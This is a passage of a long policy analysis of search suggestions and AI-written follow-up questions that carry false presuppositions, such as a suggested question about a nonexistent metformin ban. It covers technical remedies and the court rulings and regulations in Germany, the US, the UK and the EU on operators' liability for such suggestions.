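An operator can study how suggestions with false presuppositions affect users without planting any. When it introduces a filter for such suggestions, it can apply the filter to a random half of users first and compare that half with the rest. But if a false claim could lead someone to stop taking their medicine, the operator should remove the suggestion for everyone at once and give up the comparison.

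University researchers need approval from an ethics board, and Clayton and colleagues note that US boards require debriefing. A company may test a product on users without review by such a board, and those users may not know they were part of an experiment.

In the EU, researchers can apply for data from the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists what researchers may request, including individual users' exposure to content, their engagement histories and "the results of A/B tests". Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or how well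 an operator is reducing one. Operators can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds.

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes a "data standoff", in which researchers must specify the data they want without seeing what exists. Operators must publish catalogs of their data, which should help, but the catalogs don't have to be complete. The rules cover only access to data, so researchers can't use them to make an operator run a new test. If the operator has never compared users who saw a false suggestion with users who didn't, it has no results to share.

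## Choosing a remedy

An operator that finds "Why is metformin banned in the US?" among its suggestions can fix it without waiting for a trial. It can change where suggestions come from, check or reword them before anyone sees them, or hide them. Labels, report buttons and off switches come last and require more effort from readers.

### Better sources

In 2020, Hiemstra proposed generating suggestions without query logs. His program took them from anchor text, the clickable words in links on web pages. In such a system, a popular rumor becomes a suggestion only if enough websites use it as link text. Users' clicks don't affect the list, which removes the feedback loop he criticized.

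For comparison, he built a conventional autocomplete from 3.3 million different queries that people sent to AOL in spring 2006. The link-text version used 46 million phrases, each of which appeared at least 15 times in a large collection of web pages. He then tested both on completing 952 later AOL queries. A system scored 1 when it put the right query first, 0.5 when it put it second, and so on. The table shows the average scores.

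| What the user had typed | Query log | Link text |
|---|---|---|
| Three letters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| One word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| Two words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| Up to five words | 0.366 | 0.443 |

Link text did worse than the query log on the first word of a query and better from the second word on. But the link text supplied 14 times as many phrases, and the log covered only about two months of searches, whereas a big search engine has years of them. The test shows that an operator could manage without a query log, but not that its suggestions would be more accurate, because Hiemstra didn't measure how much misinformation either system suggested. Fifteen websites that repeat a rumor are enough to get it into the suggestions, people can plant links on purpose, and links may be slow to reflect the news.

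For medicines, an operator could be stricter and take questions only from pages that pharmacists or regulators have reviewed. That would probably have kept out the question about a metformin ban, but it would also leave the operator with nothing to suggest on many subjects. An operator that prefers to keep using its search log can at least stop counting searches that began with a click on a suggestion.

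### Instructions to the model

When a language model writes the suggestions, the easiest remedy is to tell it to write neutral questions, but that instruction is too vague. "Is the metformin ban permanent?" can seem neutral because it is a yes-or-no question, yet it presupposes a ban. Forbidding all presuppositions would be too strict, since even "How long does metformin take to work?" presupposes that metformin works.

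A more useful instruction is to presuppose only what a cited source states as fact and to treat the user's claims as unconfirmed. If the model follows it, then when the patient tells a chatbot that her drug is banned, the suggested queries would not assume that the ban exists unless a cited source confirms it.

Singh and colleagues, who built the MetaCues search tool, tried having a model write short messages that encourage users to think about their search. The results were "noisy" and often failed to meet the researchers' criteria, so they wrote the messages themselves and let the model choose only which version to display. Operators could do the same with follow-up prompts. "What are the side effects of [drug]?" makes no false assumption about practically any medicine, and a person has to review it only once. The suggestions would be duller, but that seems acceptable on medical subjects.

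### Checking before display

A check on suggestions can be much stricter than a check on answers, because wrongly rejecting a suggestion only shortens the list, while a chatbot that wrongly rejects a true presupposition in its answer tells the user something false.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 candidate suggestions with one presupposition each, and 130 of the presuppositions are false. With the error rates that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured for Gemini 3 Flash on simple facts, the check would pass about eight of the suggestions with false presuppositions and 664 of the other 870. The false share of what users see would drop from 13% to 1.2%, but the operator would lose 206 good suggestions. With the error rates for cancer questions, the operator would lose about 600 good suggestions. Medical lists would often be nearly empty unless people reviewed the rejected suggestions.

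Autocomplete suggestions change with every letter the user types, which leaves no time to search the web for evidence. The operator would have to check common suggestions in advance and repeat the check regularly, since a true presupposition could become false, for example if a regulator bans a drug. Follow-up prompts are easier to check because the program can do it while the user reads the answer.

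Operators publicly describe different checks. Google's rumor filter judges the pages a search leads to. Microsoft's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) report likewise says that Bing blocks suggestions that "could lead to low authority content". A question with a false presupposition can pass both checks if it leads to good pages.

### One rewrite from start to finish

An operator can often reword a suggestion that fails the check. For the metformin question, the procedure would be:

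1. Extract the presupposition, which is that the US has banned metformin.
2. Check it against a dated source. There is no ban, although several companies recalled batches of extended-release tablets in 2020.
3. Turn the presupposition into a yes-or-no question: "Is metformin banned in the US?"
4. Extract the presuppositions again. "No" is now a complete answer, so the ban is no longer one of them. "Is metformin still banned in the US?" would fail this step because it presupposes an earlier ban.
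5. Click the new question and make sure the answer opens by saying that metformin isn't banned.
6. Decide who should see it.

The last step matters because the neutral question still mentions a ban. If suggestions work like the questions in Loftus's baby carriage experiment, rewording removes about two-thirds of the errors that a false presupposition adds. The remaining third could have been due to chance in her study, but an operator has little reason to risk mentioning a ban to someone who has never heard of one.

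The reworded question should be suggested only to people who have raised the matter themselves. For example, someone who has typed "why is metformin ban" should see "is metformin banned in the us", while someone who has typed only "metformin" should see a different suggestion, such as "metformin side effects".

Another option is to replace the false presupposition with the closest true one. The query "Why did companies recall some metformin in 2020?" would help a patient who has heard an incomplete account, though it might alarm one who did not know about the recall.

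Search engines may be able to do some of this rewording with little extra work. A system that merges "is" and "why" versions of a question, as the one in Google's 2013 patent might, could keep the "is" version even when the "why" version is more popular.

The operator should remove suggestions that repeat rumors about named people rather than reword them. "Did Elyse Myers lose her baby?" is hardly kinder than the phrase TikTok displayed, and headlines that only raise wrongdoing as a question still give readers a bad impression of the person.

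### Blocking whole topics

An operator that blocks a whole topic doesn't have to judge each claim. Google doesn't allow autocomplete predictions that people could read as supporting or opposing a politician or party, or as making a claim about voting or the integrity of an election. When it expanded these rules in 2020, it said it would remove both "you can vote by phone" and "you can't vote by phone", according to Fox Business' *Google scrubs biased autocomplete suggestions from 2020 election searches*. One of these is true where the user lives, so the rule removes a true prediction along with a false one. Google accepted that it might also block some harmless predictions. Its representative David Graff said the company wanted to be "particularly conservative", NWPB's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches* reports.

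A block can also become outdated when the facts change. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, Google's autocomplete at first offered no predictions about the attempt. In a letter to Senator Roger Marshall, Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, wrote that the system blocked predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures and had not been updated after the attempt. A separate bug hid completions for "President Donald", along with some for Barack Obama and for "vice president k". This is Google's own account, but it is plausible, and it shows how a clumsy filter can look like favoritism during an election campaign.

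Other parts of Google's policy are narrower. One rule bars accusations of "serious malevolent acts" that are not supported by well-established or expert evidence. It is the only one of Google's special rules for autocomplete that depends on evidence. The rule against "potentially medically hazardous health claims" might cover the metformin question, because a patient who saw it could stop taking her medicine. But it might not, because the claim that a drug is banned is about the law. Google makes exceptions for educational and scientific material, among other things.

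When Google's staff remove a prediction, they also remove close variations. This is necessary because deleting predictions one at a time doesn't work well. Google removed "are Jews evil" in 2016, yet Hiemstra cites a report that many similar suggestions still appeared two years later.

TikTok blocks or redirects search suggestions that break its rules or become "overwhelmingly associated" with content that does, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The second test might not catch a false phrase like the one about Myers, which appeared under an innocent video and could have led mostly to other innocent videos.

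### Labels

A label such as "written by AI" is easy to add but shouldn't be the main defense, because warnings about bias didn't protect people from slanted writing suggestions. A label that corrects the false claim is more promising. If someone types "metformin ban", the search field could display "Metformin isn't banned in the US" above the suggestions, where even people who don't click a suggestion would see it. An operator would need to test this on users first, partly because the correction repeats the rumor.

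### Reports and off switches

Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft say that user reports usually get the particular suggestion removed quickly. They add that reports arrive only after people have seen the suggestion, and that users are more likely to report glaring cases than ones that take local or cultural knowledge to recognize. False presuppositions are especially unlikely to be reported, because the readers they fool have no reason to complain.

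Reporting also takes some effort. On an Android phone, the user has to touch and hold a prediction and then tap "Report this". Google warns that it "might not remove the prediction" and gives YouTube users a similar warning. Some caution is sensible, because automatically removing reported suggestions would let any organized group delete those it disliked.

The 20 people Jhaver interviewed for the 2026 study wanted a reporting button they could find, updates on their reports, and explanations of the decisions. TikTok already lets people who report content follow the outcome in the app. The interviewees also asked to see the source behind each suggestion, which would be especially useful for follow-up prompts. A patient who could see that a question about a ban came from one Reddit comment would have good reason to doubt the question's premise.

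Interviewees broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, and some also wanted fake news and stereotypes removed. They held search companies mainly responsible and expected more of them than of social media. But they found it hard to say where to draw the line between reliable information and a diversity of views. Twenty interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but they give operators a list of things to build.

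Many interviewees also wanted to block or mute suggestions or filter out certain words. Such tools suit someone tired of gossip about a celebrity, but they are much less useful against false presuppositions, because the user would have to know which falsehoods to filter out.

Switching suggestions off is a more thorough remedy. Bing lets users do this, but Microsoft doesn't say how many have. Losing suggestions would most hurt the people who need them. Miller and Record cite research in which autocomplete helped dyslexic users search as effectively as other users, although it overloaded some elderly users.

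### The case against removal

Somebody who already believes in the metformin ban might click a suggestion about it and read a correction. If the suggestion disappears, they may type "metformin ban reason" and find worse pages. Google usually answers that people can still search for whatever they like. That is true, but Miller and Record point out that users may take a lack of suggestions as a sign that there is nothing to find. This is a good argument for rewording the question for people who raise the rumor, but not for showing the false version to everyone else.

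Removing suggestions can also hide questions whose presuppositions are true but unwelcome. A crude filter for alarming claims about medicines would block "Why did Merck withdraw Vioxx?", even though Merck did withdraw it. Checking the presupposition is better here than using a list of forbidden words, provided the checker can find the evidence.

People also have innocent reasons for asking loaded questions. In Miller and Record's example, someone might search for "Why are the Ferengi greedy?", about a fictional species in *Star Trek*, to find out who holds that prejudice. Miller and Record also see some value in learning what other people wonder about, including things rarely said in public. But they assign most of the responsibility to search providers and want them to eliminate suggestions that come from organized attacks, perpetuate damaging stereotypes or attach negative traits to individuals.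 The metformin question fits none of these categories unless somebody planted it, so their list would need to include false presuppositions as well.

Removing suggestions for only one side is itself a bias. Epstein found in experiments that negative suggestions draw a disproportionate share of clicks, so hiding them for one candidate could lead people who search for the two candidates to different pages. An operator can test for this by entering the same phrases with the names of rival politicians or rival drugs and comparing which suggestions are missing.

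Outsiders could more easily judge removal practices if operators published removal figures. Microsoft reports that it intervened in 963,847 queries about the war in Ukraine in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't say how many suggestions it removed. It also warns that "over-moderation" of search could restrict access to information. This concern is serious for search results but much less so for suggestions, because hiding a suggestion doesn't remove any pages.

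### Suggestions that help

Removing suggestions altogether would also lose any benefits they have. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 300 people in Japan (282 in the analysis) used a chatbot to form opinions on policy questions, such as whether restaurants should offer doggy bags. One version of the chatbot only answered questions. A second added one-line summaries of a supporter's and an opponent's views. A third only hinted that such people existed and had their reasons, and a fourth added links users could click to ask about those reasons.

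| Chatbot | Questions per topic | Share of possible perspectives in the user's written opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.56 | 42.1% |
| Summaries of both sides | 3.54 | 47.1% (not significant) |
| Hints | 4.27 | 47.0% |
| Hints with links | 4.96 | Not significantly different from plain |

The links, the closest thing here to suggested queries, produced the most questions but no reliable gain in perspectives. People who had links typed only about two questions of their own per topic, so clicking seems to have partly replaced thinking of questions. The hints did better on perspectives, though the summaries reached almost the same average. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Presenting opposing views also suits a topic like doggy bags better than one like drug bans.

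Singh and colleagues' MetaCues study analyzed data from 146 people who used an AI search tool with or without messages such as a reminder to open the linked sources. People who got the messages searched more broadly on whether students should listen to music during exams, but there was no reliable difference on whether to ban social media for under-16s. The music result was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was one of several measures, so it could be due to chance. People who got the messages were also more confident in their opinions, but nobody yet knows whether that confidence was justified.

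The two experiments offer modest support for prompts that direct people to the evidence, though neither dealt with false claims and the MetaCues messages weren't suggested queries. A fixed follow-up prompt such as "How can I check this?" would be easy to try, because it still makes sense when the answer above it is wrong.

The right remedy depends on how the false presupposition got in:

| Cause | Remedy to try first | What can still go wrong |
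|---|---|---|
| A rumor in the search log | Check the presupposition, reword it for people who typed the rumor and drop it for others | The checker also rejects true presuppositions |
| A merger of "is" and "why" wordings | Keep the "is" version | The neutral question still raises the claim |
| A template | Use only templates that are safe for every entry | Fewer and duller suggestions |
| Clicks on the suggestion itself | Leave those clicks out of the popularity count | People may later type the rumor themselves |
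| Fake searches | Discount them, or use link text | People can plant links too |
| The user's own mistake in a chat | Tell the model to treat it as unconfirmed, then check the prompt | The model may ignore the instruction |
| A false web page or post | Use only reviewed pages for risky topics | Many subjects have no reviewed pages |
| The model's own invention | Require a source for each presupposition, or use fixed wording | The source may be wrong or out of date |
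| Gossip about a named person | Remove the phrase and its close variations | A new wording can slip through |

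## Liability to people and companies named in a suggestion

An operator that leaves a false rumor about someone among its suggestions may be held liable in court. Defamation law protects people and companies from false statements of fact that damage their reputation, and German law offers similar protection through personality rights. The operator can argue in response that a few words in a search field aren't a statement about anyone. It can also use the mirror defense, which is that the words only reflect what other people have typed or published.

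If both objections fail, the court still has to decide when the operator's duty begins. Under notice-based liability, the operator is liable only if somebody complains and it fails to act. Under direct liability, it is responsible from the first time it displays the suggestion, as a newspaper is for its own articles.

### "Scientology" and "fraud" in Germany

The leading judgment on autocomplete is *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), from Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). In May 2010, the founder of a company that sold dietary supplements and cosmetics, identified in the judgment as R.S., noticed that Google added "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to his name. He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had ever investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either.

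Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google. According to the appeal court, the suggestions conveyed only that earlier users had typed these combinations, or that the words appeared together on linked pages. The court reasoned that this was true, so R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions. He had submitted a survey of how people understood them, but the judges saw no need for an expert opinion because they considered themselves average users.

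The BGH disagreed. It thought average users expect a suggestion to be related to the name they typed, or at least consider this possible. Google designs its suggestions to be useful rather than picking them at random from an "ocean of data", and their usefulness attracts users, which gives its advertisers a larger audience. Users would therefore take the suggestions to mean that R.S. had a factual connection to fraud or Scientology.

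The BGH had no better evidence about users than the Cologne judges did, but Swann's fishbowl experiment somewhat supports its reasoning. Men who heard only the leading questions ignored them when they believed the questions had been picked at random.

The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, not other users', because Google's program had analyzed users' searches and put the words together. Google therefore couldn't use the legal protection for companies that merely store other people's information.

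That could have made Google liable for every false suggestion, but the BGH stopped short of this in several steps:

1. Developing and running autocomplete software is a lawful business and isn't aimed at harming anyone.
2. A damaging combination appears only because users have searched in a certain way.
3. Google's fault can therefore lie only in failing to take precautions, and the law can demand only precautions that are possible and reasonable.
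4. Checking every suggestion in advance would make a fast autocomplete unreasonably difficult to run, if not impossible. Filters may still be necessary in some areas, such as child pornography.
5. The duty to check therefore normally begins when the operator learns of a violation. From then on, it must also prevent similar violations in the future.

The BGH sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne. In April 2014, that court ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" but refused R.S. any compensation.

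This rule protects people who discover the suggestion and complain. The creator Landon Romano contacted TikTok about the false phrase under his videos, which would probably have triggered the duty in Germany. But the rule doesn't cover the times the suggestion was shown before the first complaint, and a person may not know what others see when they type her name.

### France, Italy and Australia

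Other countries have answered the same questions differently. *Haftet Google für seine Autocomplete-Funktion*, a 2012 survey by the German lawyer Bahr, begins with a French training center that sued Google because autocomplete suggested the word for fraud with its name.

France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, ruled for Google in June 2013, five weeks after the BGH's decision. The insurance company Lyonnaise de Garantie had sued because Google suggested "escroc" (crook) with its name. The court reasoned that an automatic process had placed the words side by side, so Google had not intended to say anything with them. The BGH, looking at the same technology, had instead asked what a reader would understand.

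A Milan court ruled against Google in 2011 after autocomplete paired a businessman's name with the Italian words for "fraud" and "con man". The court held that Google's own software had created the association. The same court ruled for Google in a similar case two years later.

In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), Australia's High Court allowed a defamation case partly about autocomplete to continue. Michael Trkulja, who had survived a shooting in a Melbourne restaurant, complained that Google displayed his picture among those of gangsters and paired his name with crime in its predictions. A lower court had thrown out the case because it found that the material couldn't be defamatory. The High Court held that ordinary users could take at least some of the material to mean that he had links to the criminal underworld. It didn't decide whether Google had defamed him.

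### An AI Overview about a "scam"

LG München I (2026) is a May 28 judgment by a Munich regional court in a case that two publishing companies brought over Google's AI Overviews. On January 20, a search for the name of their business and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) had produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the company as known for dubious practices, and mentioned subscription traps and frequent changes of name. A second overview, six days later, also mentioned invoices for phone calls that never took place. The language model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies.

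Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" to people who typed the company's name, and Google didn't dispute this. A user could therefore accept the suggestion and get an answer from Google's model that confirmed it. The publishers sued only over the overviews, so the court did not rule on the suggestion.

It held Google directly liable, for three main reasons:

- **Own words.** The model had written a new text with its own structure, including a summary, a list of warning signs and advice on what to do.
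- **Claims from nowhere.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers at all. The court gave this reason the most weight.
- **No other remedy.** The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones would have nobody to sue.

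In 2018, the BGH protected ordinary search results because the internet would be unusable without search engines and Google can't investigate every page it links to. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on.

They briefly distinguished the 2013 autocomplete judgment, writing that the publishers were complaining about a text that gives its own "answer (not question)", not about a search suggestion.

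Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse the person who made it. German press law already applies this principle to front pages. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is responsible for what it conveys to people who never open the paper. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

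The ruling is less sweeping than press coverage made it sound. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, wrote that the court's arguments "dismantle the liability shield" that Google had in Germany. But the judges left open whether the duty to check an overview begins only once Google is notified. They didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained on February 2, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. They did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations, a limit that comes from the 2018 ruling on search results. The 2013 judgment requires only that the person affected point out an unlawful violation.

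Some of the judgment's other points matter to anyone who runs a suggestion system:

- Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. Reviews by unknown customers weren't enough, so an operator could hardly defend a suggestion by pointing to one Reddit comment.
- The overview had since changed, but the court still issued an injunction because the algorithm might produce the claims again. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.
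- The court gave the model's opinions less protection than a person's, because they were the result of an algorithm and not of anybody's conviction.

The injunction is preliminary. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), and no decision on an appeal appears to have come out yet. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a Google statement that the overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". This is the mirror defense again, and it fits this case badly because the claims did not appear on any of the linked pages.

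### A Berlin court disagrees

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of what users think. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor sued because Google's AI features named cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user recognizes an AI Overview as just "a new search result format" and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. They also found that Google didn't control the text's content, because it depended on what others had published.

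The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different laws. The Berlin case was about trademarks, where the test is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication, and nobody complained that the model had invented a falsehood. But whether users regard the text as Google's own mattered in both cases, and the two courts reached incompatible conclusions about that.

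Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as well as Munich. The Berlin judgment, which he doesn't mention, is evidence against this. The Frankfurt case supports his view only in principle, since the plaintiff lost after the court found that the overview wasn't false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the BGH, which may settle part of the question, although that case concerns unfair competition, not defamation.

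### A question that a model wrote

No published ruling appears to deal with a model-written question about a named person or company. Suppose a chatbot ends an answer about company X, which has defrauded nobody, with a button that reads "Why did X defraud its customers?" This suggested question partly resembles both German cases.

| | Autocomplete, 2013 | AI Overview, 2026 | Model-written question |
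|---|---|---|---|
| Where the words came from | Earlier users' searches | Google's model | The operator's model |
| Form | A name and one other word | An answer | A question |
| Checking before display | Unreasonable, according to the BGH | Possible, according to the Munich court | Possible for follow-up prompts, harder for autocomplete |
| When the duty begins | On notice | On notice at the latest | Undecided |

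The operator would argue for the 2013 rule. The Munich judges distinguished answers from questions, and a question openly prompts the reader to find out more. The Federal Constitutional Court also ruled in 1991 that genuine questions deserve the same constitutional protection as opinions. And an operator that displays millions of suggestions can't have a person research each one.

X would reply that the BGH excused Google partly because the damaging combinations arose from what users had searched for. If the model invented the fraud allegation, users played no part in it. The BGH also worried about slowing down autocomplete, but delay is much less of a problem with follow-up prompts. X also has nobody else to sue, a problem that troubled the Munich court too.

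The 1991 ruling counts a sentence as a genuine question only if it is open to different answers, which limits how much the ruling helps the operator. "Why did X defraud its customers?" leaves the motive open but presupposes the fraud.

A false presupposition could also meet the Munich judgment's test for implied claims. The court held that it can forbid an implied claim only if the claim is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. The publishers had objected to a claim that readers might only have inferred from the overview, and they lost on that point. Readers can't make sense of "Why did X defraud its customers?" without assuming that X did. "Did X defraud its customers?" would probably fail the test, since "no" is a complete answer. The phrase "X fraud" is somewhere in between, although the BGH found in 2013 that a name and one word were enough to convey a connection.

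X has the better argument when the model invented the premise and the operator had time to check it, but the operator does when autocomplete repeats a popular search word for word. Mixed cases are harder to decide, such as when Google combined parts of different searches or a chatbot repeated an accusation that the user made first.

The difference between direct liability and the 2013 rule matters most before anyone complains. Under direct liability, X could get an injunction over the first display, whereas under the 2013 rule it would first have to notify the operator and give it a chance to act. After a complaint, the two rules require much the same thing, so an operator that responds quickly and blocks close variations faces less risk from the uncertainty.

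### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A complaint does not remove this protection, so a service can usually ignore complaints about what its users have written. The protection does not apply if the service itself is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

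Courts have applied this protection to traditional suggestions. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey dismissed claims that partly concerned suggested search terms. It reasoned that these terms show only that other users and websites have connected them with the name. The BGH had rejected this argument a year earlier.

*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) concerned a Google search extract that joined the end of one court case, about indecency with a child, to Colin O'Kroley's name, which came from the next case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had left the extract up after he complained.

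Both cases involved words that other people had written, but a precedent about questions supports the opposite conclusion. Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site from liability for those questions because the site had written them. The site eventually won because the same court decided in 2012 that housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate. But the 2008 ruling suggests that an operator can't treat a question it wrote as somebody else's content.

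### Does Section 230 cover text from a model?

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they didn't think it covered generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar that year during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a model composes its own text, so the company that runs it has helped create the content. Jess Miers, who then worked for a technology trade group, argued the same year that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output depends on what users type.

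Miers's argument works better when the user supplied most of the suggestion's content, as when someone types "X fraud" and sees "X fraud lawsuit". It works less well when someone asks about X's opening hours and then sees a button about fraud, because the user supplied none of that content.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. Someone else had made the video, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The judges stressed that the recommendation didn't depend on anything specific she had entered, and said that a video she had found through TikTok's search function might be different.

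By that reasoning, autocomplete would be safer from liability because it responds to what the user types. A phrase that TikTok places under a video for a user who hasn't searched for anything looks more like the recommendation in *Anderson*. But that ruling binds courts in only a few states, and another federal appeals court reached the opposite result about Facebook's recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025).

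### American lawsuits over false AI answers

The first American suits over AI answers have produced little law on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he soon confirmed that the story was false. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm.

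A version of the "users can check" defense therefore succeeded in Georgia a year before it failed in Munich. The Georgia case involved a single reader, a journalist who did check. A suggestion usually reaches many people without a warning next to it, and most of them won't check.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview said that the state's attorney general was suing it. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that customers had canceled contracts, and that when the company's executives typed its name into the search box, mentions of a legal settlement came up automatically. As in Munich, the suggestion and the answer supported the same falsehood. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol, but they settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the claim.

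### Can a question defame someone?

Even without Section 230, a plaintiff would have to show that the suggestion conveys a false statement of fact. American courts are reluctant to treat a question as a statement of fact. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), a newspaper had asked who would benefit more from a charity's gift packs for soldiers, the soldiers or the man who ran the charity. The appeals court accepted that a question can be defamatory if readers would reasonably take it as asserting a false fact, but it held that a question is not in itself an accusation. In *Abbas v. Foreign Policy Group* (2015), a magazine had asked whether the sons of the Palestinian president were "growing rich off their father's system". One son sued and lost, largely because the statements he sued over were questions.

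Both cases involved questions that left the accusation open, and Wegner's headline experiments suggest that even such questions can hurt a reputation. "Why did X defraud its customers?" takes the fraud for granted, and the rule in *Chapin* leaves room for treating a question like that as an assertion. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling something an opinion doesn't protect a false fact that it implies. A court could apply the same reasoning to a false fact implied by a question.

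The plaintiff also has to prove fault. A private person must normally show that the operator was at least careless. A public figure, which may include a popular TikTok creator, must show that the operator knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. This is difficult when a program wrote the question and no employee read it. It is easier after a complaint, because the operator can't say it didn't know if it keeps displaying the question after receiving evidence that the claim is false. Volokh builds on this by proposing that a company could be liable if it fails to block a specific falsehood after learning of it. That would bring American law on text composed by a model fairly close to the rule the BGH adopted for autocomplete in 2013.

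## Duties when a false suggestion names no one

The question "Why is metformin banned in the US?" could lead a patient to stop taking her medicine, but it doesn't damage anybody's reputation. Many companies make metformin, so even a manufacturer would struggle to show that the question was about its business.

The patient could try to sue over her own injury, but courts have been reluctant to treat false information as a defective product. In 1991, a US federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, holding that publishers have no duty to investigate their books' accuracy. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper column wasn't a defective product, even though it gave the time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin in hours instead of minutes. Neither case involved text that a company's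 own model had written, but a patient can't count on a court to treat such text differently. The remaining duties come mainly from rules that regulators enforce.

### Britain's rule on search suggestions

Britain has a rule written specifically for search suggestions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. Measure ICS F1 in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) applies to general search engines that predict searches and have more than seven million monthly users in the UK. It asks operators to do two things:

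1. Give users an easy way to report suggestions that they think lead toward priority illegal content, a category that includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and drug dealing.
2. Consider whether a reported suggestion creates "a clear and material risk" of users encountering illegal content and, if it does, stop suggesting it to anyone in the UK.

The metformin question would almost certainly pass, because being wrong about a drug's legal status isn't a crime and the question leads mostly to lawful pages. Like Google's and Bing's own filters, the measure is based on where a suggestion leads and doesn't account for what it presupposes.

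The measure also appears to cover only autocomplete, not People Also Ask (PAA) boxes or follow-up prompts, because Ofcom defines the feature as one "embedded in the search field". The Act's general duties extend to the design of the whole search engine, so an operator can't ignore a PAA question that leads to drug dealers, but F1 doesn't give users a way to report it.

Operators don't have to follow the code, but if they follow it, the law treats them as complying with the duties the code covers. If they choose another method, they must keep a record of what they did and why they think it is enough.

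The code took effect in March 2025, according to the UK government's explanatory memorandum. The wording above comes from a draft that Ofcom published on June 25, 2026, and marked as not in force. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), which went to Parliament that month, adds a measure against intimate image abuse and does not change F1. The June 25 draft also includes changes that Ofcom had not yet submitted, so operators should check the current code before relying on this wording.

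### Systemic risks under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies better to the metformin question because it isn't limited to illegal content. It requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" that their design and algorithms create, including risks to public health. That duty doesn't depend on where a suggestion appears, so it can cover autocomplete, PAA and follow-up prompts.

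The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) summarizes the main duties. Operators must assess the risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find, and independent auditors check their compliance. The law's preamble adds that operators should test their assumptions with the groups most affected, which would mean patients for suggestions about medicines.

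The weakness of these duties is that they cover only "systemic" risks. One false question about one drug probably doesn't qualify, though hundreds about common medicines might, and the law sets no number. The patient therefore can't use these duties to demand that Google remove a particular suggestion. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but she would have to prove that Google had failed to reduce a systemic risk and that this failure made her stop her treatment.

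The European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of an operator's worldwide turnover. EUbusiness reported that in 2024 the Commission demanded internal documents from Bing because it suspected a breach over generative AI risks, including "hallucinations". So the Commission already considers invented facts a possible systemic risk, though that request wasn't about suggestions.

### What operators' risk reports contain

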